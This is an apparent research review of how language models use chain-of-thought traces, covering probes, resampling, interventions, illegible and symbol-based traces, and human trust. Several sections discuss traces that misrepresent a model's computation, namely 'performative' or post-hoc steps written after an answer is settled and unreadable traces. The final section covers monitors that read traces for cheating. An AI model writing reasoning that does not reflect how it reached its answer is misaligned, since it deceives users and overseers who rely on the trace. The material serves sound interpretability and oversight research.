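A stretch of the trace where the potential stays flat may still be useful. If a model always gets a long multiplication right, writing it out won't raise the potential, because every continuation from an earlier point would include it anyway. The model may still need the result to reach the answer. The measure therefore detects steps the model is unlikely to produce again, but it can miss other steps the model needs.

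Sharp jumps are compatible with the smooth decline that Wang and Wei saw when they cut traces from the end. If 100 traces each had one decisive sentence at a random point, cutting the last 30% of every trace would remove about 30 of those sentences. Average accuracy would then fall smoothly as more text was cut, even though each trace depended on a single sentence.

The decisive steps can also help other models. Qwen3-0.6B solved more AIME 2025 problems when it continued from the first 20% of a trace by Qwen3-32B, and it also gained from traces by gpt-oss-20b, which is from another model family. The first fifth of a long trace is less likely than the end to state the answer, so leakage of the answer is a weaker explanation here. In a similar test with Qwen2.5 models, the partial traces came from the solutions that a stronger model wrote after it had finished thinking. These solutions contain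 fewer detours, so 20% of one may reveal more than 20% of an ordinary trace.

Another way to divide a trace is by how predictable its words are. Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026), in *Shorthand for Thought*, distinguish formulaic phrases, such as "let us verify", from text about the specific problem, such as equations and intermediate results. Once a formulaic phrase begins, the model can usually predict the rest. They added 250 common sequences as single tokens to the vocabulary of each of three models and trained the models to use them, which shortened traces by 8.1% on average.

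This experiment is a small test of the forward-pass-computation hypothesis, because the model gets fewer passes while the text stays readable and complete. If passes mattered regardless of content, accuracy should have fallen slightly. It clearly fell in one of 15 combinations of model and benchmark and stayed within two points in three. The other eleven results were too uncertain to show either. These results are consistent with these passes contributing little, but they can't confirm it.

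Predictable words may still be useful. "Let us verify" contains no information about the problem, but it can start a check that finds an error. In the same study, correct traces had more verification and recovery phrases than incorrect ones. The researchers sorted the tokens by predictability but did not test whether removing the formulaic ones changed the answers.

Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, removed text from traces and concluded that the middle matters least. Models attended most to the beginning and end of the trace when writing their answers, and removing a section from the middle changed the answer less than removing one of the same size from either end. However, the researchers measured how similar the new answer was to the old one, not whether it was correct.

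In a related test, a model rewrote one section of the trace. The perplexity of the original answer was 1.54 with the original trace, 1.52 with a new middle, 1.56 with a new beginning and 1.58 with a new end. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the answer's tokens a higher probability. These values correspond to average probabilities per token of about 65%, 66%, 64% and 63%, so the differences are tiny. The end of a trace is also where a stated answer is most likely to appear.

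Hwang and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on traces with about 20% of all tokens removed from the middle. Average scores on three benchmarks were 1.1 to 1.7 points higher than after training on complete traces. For the largest model, nearly all of that gain came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. These results concern what a model can learn from a trace. A model might learn well from incomplete traces but still need to write complete ones when it answers questions.

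Researchers also disagree about how to identify the important parts. A post on the forum LessWrong, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, reports little overlap between the sentences that different measures marked as important. It used different models for different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. But the measures also capture different properties, since a sentence can make a correct solution more likely even if the model doesn't attend to it when answering.

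### A supplied trace is not what the model would have written

Most of these experiments make a model answer from text that it didn't write or that someone has altered. This is a problem because the model might never have produced those tokens, and it may respond differently to strange text than to its own. Authorship alone makes no difference, since a network computes the same values from the same tokens whoever wrote them.

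Wang and Reid measured this with speculative decoding, in which one model proposes tokens and another accepts or rejects each one based on how likely it would have been to write that token itself. The models rejected the first token of all 335 verbose rewrites in the test, even when the same network had written the rewrite under a different prompt. This shows only that the rewrites began in an unusual way, since the rest might have been more typical. Scrambled traces and random tokens are presumably even more unusual, which could explain part of the accuracy that models lose when given them, apart from the missing content.

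Forcing the model to answer at once is also artificial. Ballon and colleagues took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to a second, usually stronger model. On GPQA Diamond, given the first 20% of such a trace, the second model was right in 21% to 34% of cases if it had to answer immediately and in 43% to 68% if it could keep reasoning. Given 80% of the trace, even the models that could keep reasoning were right only 26% to 50% of the time, and they often repeated the first model's wrong answer. Requiring an immediate answer therefore exaggerates how much an early mistake would matter in normal use, though long wrong traces do mislead models.

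Natural samples avoid these problems but give the experimenter less control. In Wang and Reid's matched pairs, the model wrote both traces, but the experiment did not control why one was longer. Bachmann and colleagues come closest to combining natural text with control by letting a model continue from its own unedited words, but they can measure only the traces the model happened to write. All of these methods start from existing text, which already contains the results of whatever the model computed while writing it. An experiment on readers can therefore measure how much those results help, but not how the writer got them.

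## When the answer forms inside the model

Researchers can study how a model arrives at its answer by reading its activations while it writes. If the activations already contain the answer at the first sentence, the rest of the chain of thought did not produce it. If the answer appears only after a particular calculation, that calculation probably helped. Studies have found both patterns, sometimes in the same model.

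### Probes, forced answers and readers

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations. To train one, researchers run the model on many questions, save the activations, and label them with the model's final answer, whether or not it is correct. They adjust the probe until it predicts those answers, leaving the model unchanged, and then test it on new questions.

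Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes on two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For R1, a probe that read one token at a time predicted the model's choice on four-option questions only 31.9% of the time, little better than guessing. They therefore used a probe that combines all the tokens so far. In simplified form, it computes

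P(A, B, C or D) = softmax(W Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ),

where hᵢ is the list of activations at token i in one layer, aᵢ is the weight the probe gives that token, W turns the weighted sum into four scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The training traces stopped at random points, so the probe can give a reading at any stage. Averaged over all stages, it was right 88.0% of the time.

A probe might compute the answer itself from information about the question in the activations. Boppana and colleagues trained another probe on random labels to rule this out, and it scored 28.2%. But no probe can learn to predict random labels on new questions, so this control can't show whether the original probe computes the answer. Forcing the model to answer is a better check because the model itself has to choose an option.

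The researchers forced the model to answer at each stage of the trace. They also had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and predict the first model's choice. They told Gemini not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" unless the text leaned towards an option. Its score therefore measures what the trace has revealed and leaves out guesses a reader could make from the question alone. For example, a person who knows the answer to an easy question might predict the model's choice before reading any of the trace.

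### Easy and hard questions

The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall. On these, both the probe and forced answers predicted R1's final choice well from the start of the trace, long before Gemini could. On a question about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe gave option B a probability above 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's estimate stayed the same.

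Boppana and colleagues call such a trace "performative" because it reads like a search for an answer that the model has already chosen. Palod and colleagues had used the word in 2025 for long traces that don't reflect a problem's difficulty. The experiment measures only timing, so it doesn't show that the model is performing for an audience, as the word suggests. Training that rewards only right answers could produce the same behaviour, since it gives no reward for stopping early or stating confidence.

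On the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond, the probe and forced answers began with much lower accuracy and improved as the trace went on. To compare the two question sets, Boppana and colleagues calculated the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and Gemini's rose. This difference is large if the probe is accurate throughout while Gemini catches up, and near zero if both improve together.

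| Model and questions | Probe compared with Gemini | Forced answer compared with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is sharp for R1 but not for gpt-oss, whose score on the hard questions is still about half its score on the easy ones. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of Gemini throughout would score zero, so a score near zero doesn't mean the text reveals everything.

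The probe's low early accuracy on GPQA Diamond could partly be due to the probe itself, which the researchers had trained only on MMLU-Redux. Over the whole trace, it was right 67.8% of the time for R1 and 50.7% for gpt-oss. But forced answers, which don't depend on a probe, follow the same pattern.

Difficulty also depends on the model. On MMLU-Redux, probe averages for the distilled versions of R1 ranged from 55.4% for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to 73.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model. In the smallest model, the answer became decodable mainly in the second half of the trace. A smaller model may have to work through a question that the full R1 can answer from memory.

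The probe and the forced answer sometimes disagreed. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, even though the probe could still predict the model's eventual choice. An interrupted model may answer from the calculation it is in the middle of.

### Backtracking and stopping early

If a model has already settled on an answer, a phrase such as "wait, let me reconsider" could appear without any actual reconsideration. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* claims that such changes of course occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows a large shift in the answer. The paper's detailed results show a weaker pattern. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. Changes of course made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. For gpt-oss,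 the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

The comparison group also includes every trace that missed the 90% mark, even if its reading barely moved. Reconsiderations didn't reliably coincide with changes in the reading. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a 20-percentage-point shift in the reading as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA Diamond. A "wait" is therefore some evidence that the answer is unsettled, but it doesn't reliably show when the answer changes.

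The probe can also save computation by stopping the model once the probe's prediction is confident enough and using that prediction as the answer. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond at similar accuracy. The detailed results for R1 show savings of 68% on MMLU-Redux and 50% on GPQA Diamond, with 97% of the original accuracy on both. Most of the text on easy questions seems unnecessary for the answer, but on hard questions the model needed roughly half of its trace or more.

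### How often the internal and written answers match

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared when nine open models reached an answer internally with when they wrote it, across seven benchmarks. Their main probe was the logit lens, which needs no training and had revealed intermediate results at filler positions. At each step, they count the model as committed if the lens gives the correct answer's token a probability above 30%. They count the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the trace. The two measures match if both conditions hold or neither does.

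Suppose a trace has ten steps, the lens detects the answer from step 3 onwards, and the answer first appears in the text at step 8. The two measures match at steps 1 and 2 and at steps 8 to 10, so the score is 50%. Li and colleagues found an average score of 61.9% across all models and benchmarks.

A score can be high even when the trace doesn't track the computation. If the lens never detects the answer and the text states it only at the last of ten steps, the score is 90%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.9% on GPQA Diamond, yet in a follow-up test on 40 of the benchmark's questions, its ordinary traces led to no correct answers. Random guessing would have gotten about ten right, so the researchers may have extracted the answers incorrectly.

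Other scores are also hard to explain by how the models reason. On MMLU-Pro, the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 89.5%, 19.3% and 89.7%. A gradual change with size would be easier to interpret.

The lens can also miss an answer that the model has effectively reached. In one problem, Qwen2.5-14B had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It used a standard inequality to show that the value is at least (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16, but the lens gave the answer a probability of 0. At the next step the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the probability was 1. In this case the lens detected only that the model was about to write 16.

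Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into overlapping types. They labeled 58.0% "confabulated steps", which they described as text the model writes after it has settled on an answer. But their rule requires only a mismatch at a step where the probability hardly changes, so it also covers steps where the answer is already in the text but the lens does not detect it. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from traces in which the lens was not at least two steps ahead of the text, so early commitment may explain fewer of the mismatches than the label suggests.

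### Does poorer matching go with larger gains?

Li and colleagues also compared the matching score with the gain in accuracy from writing a trace, using the five models for which they had no-trace results on the seven benchmarks (35 combinations). The traces raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 68.6%, and the gains tended to be larger where the match was poorer (r = −0.42).

This seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues, who found the largest gap between internal and written answers on easy questions, where a trace is least necessary. But the association comes almost entirely from ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles about made-up categories such as "wumpus". Without ProsQA, the correlation is +0.09, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation is also negative within each of the five models, but those correlations all include ProsQA, so they don't provide independent support.

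ProsQA stands out on both measures. Models got almost none of its puzzles right without a reasoning trace and more than 94% with one, while their matching scores were nearly all below 37%. In one example, the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 80% from the first step, yet the model wrote more than 30 further steps. If the model had already solved the puzzle at the first step, it is odd that models did so badly when they had to answer directly.

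The lens may be detecting something less specific than a solution. It reads a single token, and several of the made-up names share pieces such as "ump", so a high probability for one piece may not identify one name. The near-zero scores without traces could also be partly due to answers in the wrong format. Or the model may work out the answer while writing the first step, which it couldn't do in a direct answer. The correlation doesn't distinguish between these hypotheses.

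Even a robust correlation across benchmarks would not show that a poorly matched trace helps more, because planning puzzles could need long traces and also happen to give strange readings. To test the connection, researchers would have to compare well-matched and poorly matched traces on the same questions.

### From a decodable answer to the model's decision

An answer that a probe can read early may still change. In one example from *Reasoning Theater*, R1 was given a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3. R1 first favoured an option that fits Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that option rose to 90%. At step 38, R1's reasoning text addressed the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's reading changed. Stopping the model at 90% confidence would have returned the first answer.

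*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests whether the information that a probe reads can affect the answer. Probes trained on activations from before the trace began predicted the model's answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one answer above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe had learned flipped the model's answer much more often than pushing them in unrelated directions, so general disruption can't explain the whole effect.

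These results still don't establish that the model decides on an answer before the trace and then writes towards it. The push might only make one answer more likely at the moment the model states it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* doesn't rule this out.

Li and colleagues instead removed the part of the activations that points towards the answer token. The largest effect was on one model's ProsQA answers, where 11 of 20 (55%) changed from right to wrong or the reverse. This result is for the most effective of four removal strengths. Some outputs collapsed into repetitions of "ump", so part of the effect may be damage to the model's ability to write.

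### Late steps can be redundant without early ones being filler

Suppose an answer becomes decodable at step 10 of a 40-step trace and never changes. The last 30 steps may be unnecessary, but the model may have needed the first 10 to find the answer. Early-stopping results on GPQA Diamond fit this pattern, since the probe could predict the answer confidently only after a substantial part of the trace.

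A stable answer also doesn't prove that later steps do nothing. A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, but it could have corrected a mistake if there had been one. Li and colleagues argue that their confabulated steps were not such checks, because the model's answer never changed during any of the 1,704 they examined. But they defined these steps partly by how little the answer's probability changed, so their selection largely guaranteed this result.

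They also cut traces at confabulated steps and made the models answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after cuts at random steps, and 2.8 points higher than after cuts one or two steps away. However, some advantage was to be expected, because they had chosen the confabulated step where the lens gave the correct answer its highest probability. On MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, accuracy was practically no higher than after cuts at nearby steps.

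In another test, they left the trace complete but replaced one confabulated step with text from a different trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about two points when they replaced other steps. The smaller drop supports their view that confabulated steps contribute less. The test also shows that a single step matters little on average, perhaps because traces often repeat their results.

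### Which sentences change the outcome

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for influential sentences in the part of the trace where the answer is still open. They used a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters and ten competition problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences.

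At each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second group, they kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. If p is the distribution of final answers with the original sentence and p′ the distribution with a different one, the sentence's importance is

D(p′ ‖ p) = Σₐ p′(a) log(p′(a) / p(a)),

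where the sum runs over all final answers a. Suppose the original sentence leads to the right answer 80% of the time and to one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, while other sentences lead to them 40% and 60% of the time. The importance is then 0.4 log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38 with natural logarithms. A sentence that makes no difference scores 0.

Sentences that planned or expressed doubt, including backtracking, scored higher than those that recalled facts or calculated. When the researchers instead forced the model to answer before and after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. A plan may make a calculation almost inevitable without supplying its result, so the forced answer changes only when the model writes the calculation.

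One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first works toward 20, because there are five digits and each corresponds to four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 0110 and the leading zero doesn't count. Deciding to check the first digit could make 19 the model's likely answer before it has written any of the conversion.

These results don't conflict with the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems on which the model often reached different answers, and they left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations agreed. They show that some sentences can change the model's answer while it is still unsettled, but not how much of an ordinary trace has this effect. Two other measures of importance, based on attention between sentences, correlated only modestly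 with the resampling measure, with average rank correlations of about 0.2.

### Measuring can change the mechanism

Many tests check whether a model uses its trace by changing a number in it and seeing whether the answer changes. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), for example, calls a step "decorative" if small changes like this have little effect on a forced answer. But a model may react to an altered step by relying on something else.

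*Schrödinger's CoT*, a 2026 Brown University paper by Kang, Musker and colleagues, studied this with three-digit additions and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For 111 + 435, the trace contains "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". The researchers changed the second 511 to 611 and let the model write the next sum. Across 256 such problems, the model followed the change (writing 641 in this example) only 21.1% of the time. When they changed both copies of 511, it followed the change every time, which suggests that it wasn't simply ignoring the number in the first test.

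The final answer showed the same redundancy. The trace states the total twice before the model answers. Changing only the second statement never affected the answer, but changing both affected it in 99.2% of cases.

Attention patterns determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. To find out why a single change had so little effect, Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns on unaltered problems, then made it use those patterns on the altered ones. The model then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with only 14.7% when the patterns came from other altered problems, so the increase did not come merely from fixing the patterns. The model seems to detect the inconsistency and shift its attention away from the altered number.

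The model's free continuations also suggest that it detects the errors. The researchers labelled 60 of them by hand. In 44, the model openly corrected the mistake. In eight, it continued with the error but still gave the right total, and in six it added an extra step, such as "252 + 500 − 325", to return to the right total. Only two carried the error through to the answer. So when the answer stays the same after a step is altered, as it often did in Lanham and colleagues' 2023 tests, the model may have corrected the error rather than ignored the trace.

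The experiment tests a simple task that the model may be able to do without a reasoning trace, and the attention results come from a step where the effect was especially strong. Making the model use attention patterns from other problems is also an intervention, so 73.3% isn't a clean measure of how much it normally relies on the number.

The objection applies most directly to experiments that alter or replace steps, and possibly to those that change activations. It applies less to resampling, because the model writes all the text. Forced answers leave the earlier text intact but still interrupt the model. The objection doesn't apply to probes, because recording activations leaves the run unchanged.

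## Whether a trace that helps the model also informs the reader

Readers of a model's trace usually want to know whether to believe the answer, or why the model gave it. A trace can raise accuracy without helping with either. In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore stop calling intermediate tokens reasoning or thoughts. Researchers who work on AI oversight still want to read traces, because even a flawed one may reveal that a model is doing something it shouldn't.

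### The case against calling traces thoughts

The position paper covers the raw tokens that a model writes before its answer, not the summaries that companies show users or the explanations that a model writes afterwards. It rejects the idea that a user can read the raw tokens as a logical route to the solution, but it does not object to research on how they help the model.

They argue in part that rewarding right answers doesn't select for valid steps. In their group's maze experiments, this raised accuracy without reliably making the traces more valid.

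Kambhampati and colleagues also think readers give too much weight to a trace's style. Models learn from human text, so their traces contain phrases such as "hmm" and "wait a minute". DeepSeek drew attention to an "aha moment" in its model's traces. A person says "aha" when their thinking has just changed, but Kambhampati and colleagues point out that a model's next forward pass differs from the last one only in having one more token of input.

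That is also true of the 7 in "3 + 4 = 7", which the model can use in its next pass, so the argument doesn't show that "aha" has no function. Measurements are better evidence, but the results are mixed. Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences expressing doubt affected the final answer more than most other sentences did. Boppana and colleagues found that changes of course in the text only loosely matched changes in the answer they could decode.

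Kambhampati and colleagues argue that treating traces as thoughts can also mislead researchers. DeepSeek saw the growing length of traces during training as a sign that its model was learning to reason. They suggest instead that training spreads the reward for a right answer evenly over all the tokens, which can favour longer traces whether or not the extra tokens help. They also object to DeepSeek's retraining of the model to stop it mixing English and Chinese. They say this lowered accuracy, and that nobody measured any improvement in the validity of the traces.

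The most practical concern Kambhampati and colleagues raise is false trust. People often use a model because they can't solve the problem themselves, and a trace that sounds like a careful person may persuade them to accept a wrong answer. The researchers recommend basing trust on a check of the solution itself, either by the user or by an outside program. They make an exception for commands that a model sends to other software, because those have to mean something outside the model, and the model may not be able to undo their effects.

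Kambhampati and colleagues' conclusion is more moderate than their paper's title. They accept that a trace can have a meaning people can read, but argue that this may be a coincidence of training on human text and that users can't rely on it. The evidence supports the warning against relying on traces better than it supports the idea of a coincidence. In Puduppully and colleagues' arithmetic study, valid traces ended in right answers far more often than invalid ones, which a coincidence would not explain.

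### Traces as learned prompt augmentations

If traces aren't thoughts, they need some other description. Kambhampati and colleagues tentatively describe traces as additions to the prompt that make a correct solution more likely. The model has to learn a function that finds such an addition, PA, for each task T:

PA = f_θ(T, LLM),

where LLM is the model itself and θ stands for the learned parameters.

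Because T is an input to this function, the added text can differ from one problem to the next. For (3 + 4) × 5, it could be "3 + 4 = 7". It could also be the letter Q, if the model has learned to write Q when a partial result is 7 and to treat Q as 7 afterwards. A reader wouldn't know what Q meant, but it would give the next pass the result it needed. An unreadable trace may therefore be about the problem rather than filler.

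Kambhampati and colleagues support the idea that a trace can help the model without informing the reader. They cite research in which strings that look like nonsense change a model's responses, and models that pass internal vectors forward instead of words. These examples show that input doesn't have to be readable to affect a model, but they don't show that ordinary traces work the same way.

The paper remarks that the trace may bring an unfamiliar problem closer to the model's training data. Researchers could test the proposal by measuring whether helpful traces make a problem look more like the training problems.

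### The same tokens as state and as English

Levy and colleagues see the tokens as the state of a computation, and they describe two mistakes people make when they read that state as an explanation in English.

A trace can leave out steps, so it is a mistake to assume that it is complete. A program for the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) could compute two numbers in each cycle and write down only the second, recomputing the others whenever it needed them. It would write 1, 5 and 42, which are all correct, but a reader would never see the 2 or the 14. A trace that serves as the program's state only has to contain what the next cycle needs, so it can be incomplete as a log of what happened.

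The other mistake is to assume that the tokens mean the same thing to the model as they do to the reader. In Levy and colleagues' example of the program that adds 10 to every number it writes, the numbers mean something different to the program than to the reader. They suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could likewise be the model's code for something else.

A trace could help the model without informing the reader, but this is probably not the usual case for numbers. A model learns what to write after a 7 from text in which 7 means seven. When Kang and colleagues changed both copies of a number in an addition, gpt-oss-20b calculated with the new value, so it was using the number's ordinary meaning. This kind of test is harder to run on a word such as "wait", because its ordinary meaning doesn't determine what should come next.

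Levy and colleagues also treat it as settled that the tokens are not a faithful explanation. The studies they cite support only the narrower claim that traces sometimes omit what influenced an answer or contain details that the model ignores. Those studies do not settle whether language could serve as both a working state and a faithful explanation.

Kambhampati and colleagues advise people to stop looking for user-readable meaning in the tokens, while Levy and colleagues want researchers to work out how the model itself encodes and decodes them.

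### A trace made of new symbols

Some researchers have deliberately trained models to write traces that nobody can read. In *Thinking Without Words*, a team at IBM gave models 64 new symbols and let them write up to 128 of them before answering. One example is about a car that travels from A to B at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour and returns at 80 km/h, taking four hours in all. An ordinary trace sets up the equation

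d/60 + 0.5 + d/80 = 4

and finds that d is 120 km. The new kind of trace is a row of labels such as "C AE F A BB D", followed by the same answer.

The symbols mean nothing to the model at first, so the researchers use ordinary written solutions to train it. The model receives a problem, a written solution, a random row of symbols and the answer. The symbols can attend to the written solution, but the answer can attend only to the problem and the symbols. Anything the answer gains from the written solution therefore has to pass through the positions of the symbols. The researchers express this limit as

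I(C; Y | X, Z) ≤ I(C; H | X, Z).

Here C is the written solution, Y the answer, X the problem, Z the row of symbols and H the model's activations at those symbols. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that the answer can't contain more information about the written solution than the activations do.

Next, the researchers remove the written solution. The model writes symbols from the problem alone, and they train it to answer from those symbols. After three rounds of both steps, they use reinforcement learning, with gpt-oss-20b scoring the outputs.

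The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B, with the average number of tokens in the trace and answer together.

| Training | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% (1,205) | 44.9% (767) | 23.3% (3,981) |
| Answers without traces | 85.8% (394) | 39.4% (499) | 18.9% (2,745) |
| Ordinary traces, then reinforcement learning | 92.6% (1,671) | 51.5% (1,382) | 25.6% (9,343) |
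| New symbols, then reinforcement learning | 90.8% (144) | 50.5% (174) | 24.4% (3,438) |

On MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, reasoning with the symbols scored within two points of reasoning with ordinary traces and used far fewer tokens. A model that repeated a pause token instead scored only 78.6% on MATH-500, with traces of about the same length. But the pause model did not go through the same stages of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing among different symbols.

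Shuffling the symbols tests more directly whether the model uses their order. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, which is about what it was before training. The model therefore seems to use the order, although the drop could also occur because a shuffled row is unlike anything the model normally writes. Giving the model symbols from a different problem would test more directly whether the symbols carry information about the problem it is solving.

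The researchers call the symbols a "reasoning language", partly because the model uses a few of them very often and most of them rarely, as people do with words. That pattern doesn't show what any symbol means, or whether it means anything. The researchers also report similar trends with vocabularies of 1 to 512 symbols. Traces made from a single symbol can differ only in length, so if the trends hold at that size, the choice of symbols may contribute less than the word "language" suggests.

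The AIME result is weaker evidence for unreadable reasoning. The outputs averaged 3,438 tokens, but no more than 128 could be symbols, so at least 96% of the text was ordinary writing after the symbols. The model probably did much of its reasoning there, where a person could read it.

### Traces that turn into nonsense

Traces can also become hard to read unintentionally. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models on GPQA Diamond. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ (an open model from the makers of Qwen) often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their traces, but their final responses were coherent. Claude models' traces were easier to read.

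In one case, R1 had to work out how many products a chemical reaction could have. The trace began in plain English and gradually broke down until it contained "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". The words "thus answer a 2" came soon afterwards, so even this part of the trace contained at least a little information about the problem.

To test whether the model needed such text, Jose cut QwQ's traces where they became illegible and made it answer immediately. It then gave 36% more wrong answers. Something after the cut was therefore useful, but it may not have been the illegible text, because the cut also removed any later readable passages, including statements of the answer, and left the model less room to work on the problem.

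In another test, QwQ answered each question 100 times. Across attempts at the same question, the correlation between legibility and accuracy averaged only about 0.06. The less legible attempts did no better, which is evidence against the idea that the strange text is a more efficient private language. Traces were also less legible on harder questions, so a comparison across different questions could have made illegible text look harmful when the questions were simply harder.

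How a company hosts a model may affect how much nonsense the model writes. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found the original result surprising and reran the experiment through a different hosting company. One commenter on the post mentioned similar difficulties reproducing the result for R1. Another found illegible traces fairly consistently after excluding some hosting companies, but found fewer at a low temperature, which makes the model pick unlikely tokens less often. Some of the nonsense could therefore come from unlucky token choices that disrupt the rest of the trace. This makes it harder to treat illegible traces as a fixed product of reinforcement learning.

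### Which traces people find clear

Even a trace in ordinary English can be hard to follow. Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to rate traces for questions about overlapping dates. Each group of 25 saw five examples of one kind of trace: R1's own traces, GPT-4o-mini's short summaries of them, GPT-4o-mini's explanations based on them, or the program-built correct traces from the fine-tuning experiments.

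The table gives some of the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers call them medians, but figures such as 4.84 are more likely to be averages.

| Rating | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program-built traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| I understood why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| The reasoning fits the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
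| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People found R1's traces the least clear and most tiring, although these were usually the best training material. They found the program-built traces the clearest, but these were generally the worst training material. In an earlier account of the study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) report that R1's traces and the program-built ones differed significantly on every rating they tested.

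Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should train models on whatever traces work best and write explanations for users separately. The advice is reasonable, but the study doesn't show that clarity makes a trace less useful to a model. The program-built traces are short partly because they leave out the comparison of dates. A trace that compared the dates briefly and clearly might do well on both measures.

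R1's traces also scored above the midpoint of the scale on clarity, so people could follow them to some extent. The high ratings for the summaries suggest that length and repetition caused much of the difficulty in following the traces. The participants rated only how clear a trace seemed, so their ratings can't show whether it described what the model had done.

### Whether a trace makes people trust wrong answers

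False trust depends on which answers people accept, so researchers have to test it with both right and wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, assigned about 25 people to each of five conditions. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from a very hard Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry, so most could not check an answer themselves. Each person judged eight answers from R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

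| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1's trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People in this study who saw a trace accepted more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. The figures therefore don't support the position paper, which cites the study as evidence that traces make people more likely to accept wrong answers. False trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, fell from 47.3% without a trace to 41.9% with one. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers.

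However, the study is too small to rule out a moderate increase in false trust. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each condition, the margin of error on the difference between seeing a trace and seeing nothing is roughly ±14 percentage points. The apparent advantage of showing arguments on both sides is uncertain for the same reason.

Other results suggest that traces might still mislead some people. When participants rated a trace as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. Palod and colleagues take this as a sign that convincing traces make errors harder to spot. But people who have already decided that an answer is right may also be more likely to rate its trace as helpful, and the study can't separate these two explanations.

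People who reported that they couldn't solve a problem seemed to benefit from traces, judging 58.9% of answers correctly with a trace and 46.7% without one. False trust is the greatest concern for this group. However, sorting people by how well they knew each problem leaves even fewer judgements to compare.

### What a monitor needs from a trace

In oversight research, a monitor (a person or another model) reads traces for signs that a model is cheating, exceeding its instructions or relying on something it shouldn't. Omissions from the trace are therefore a bigger problem for the monitor than mistakes in the reasoning.

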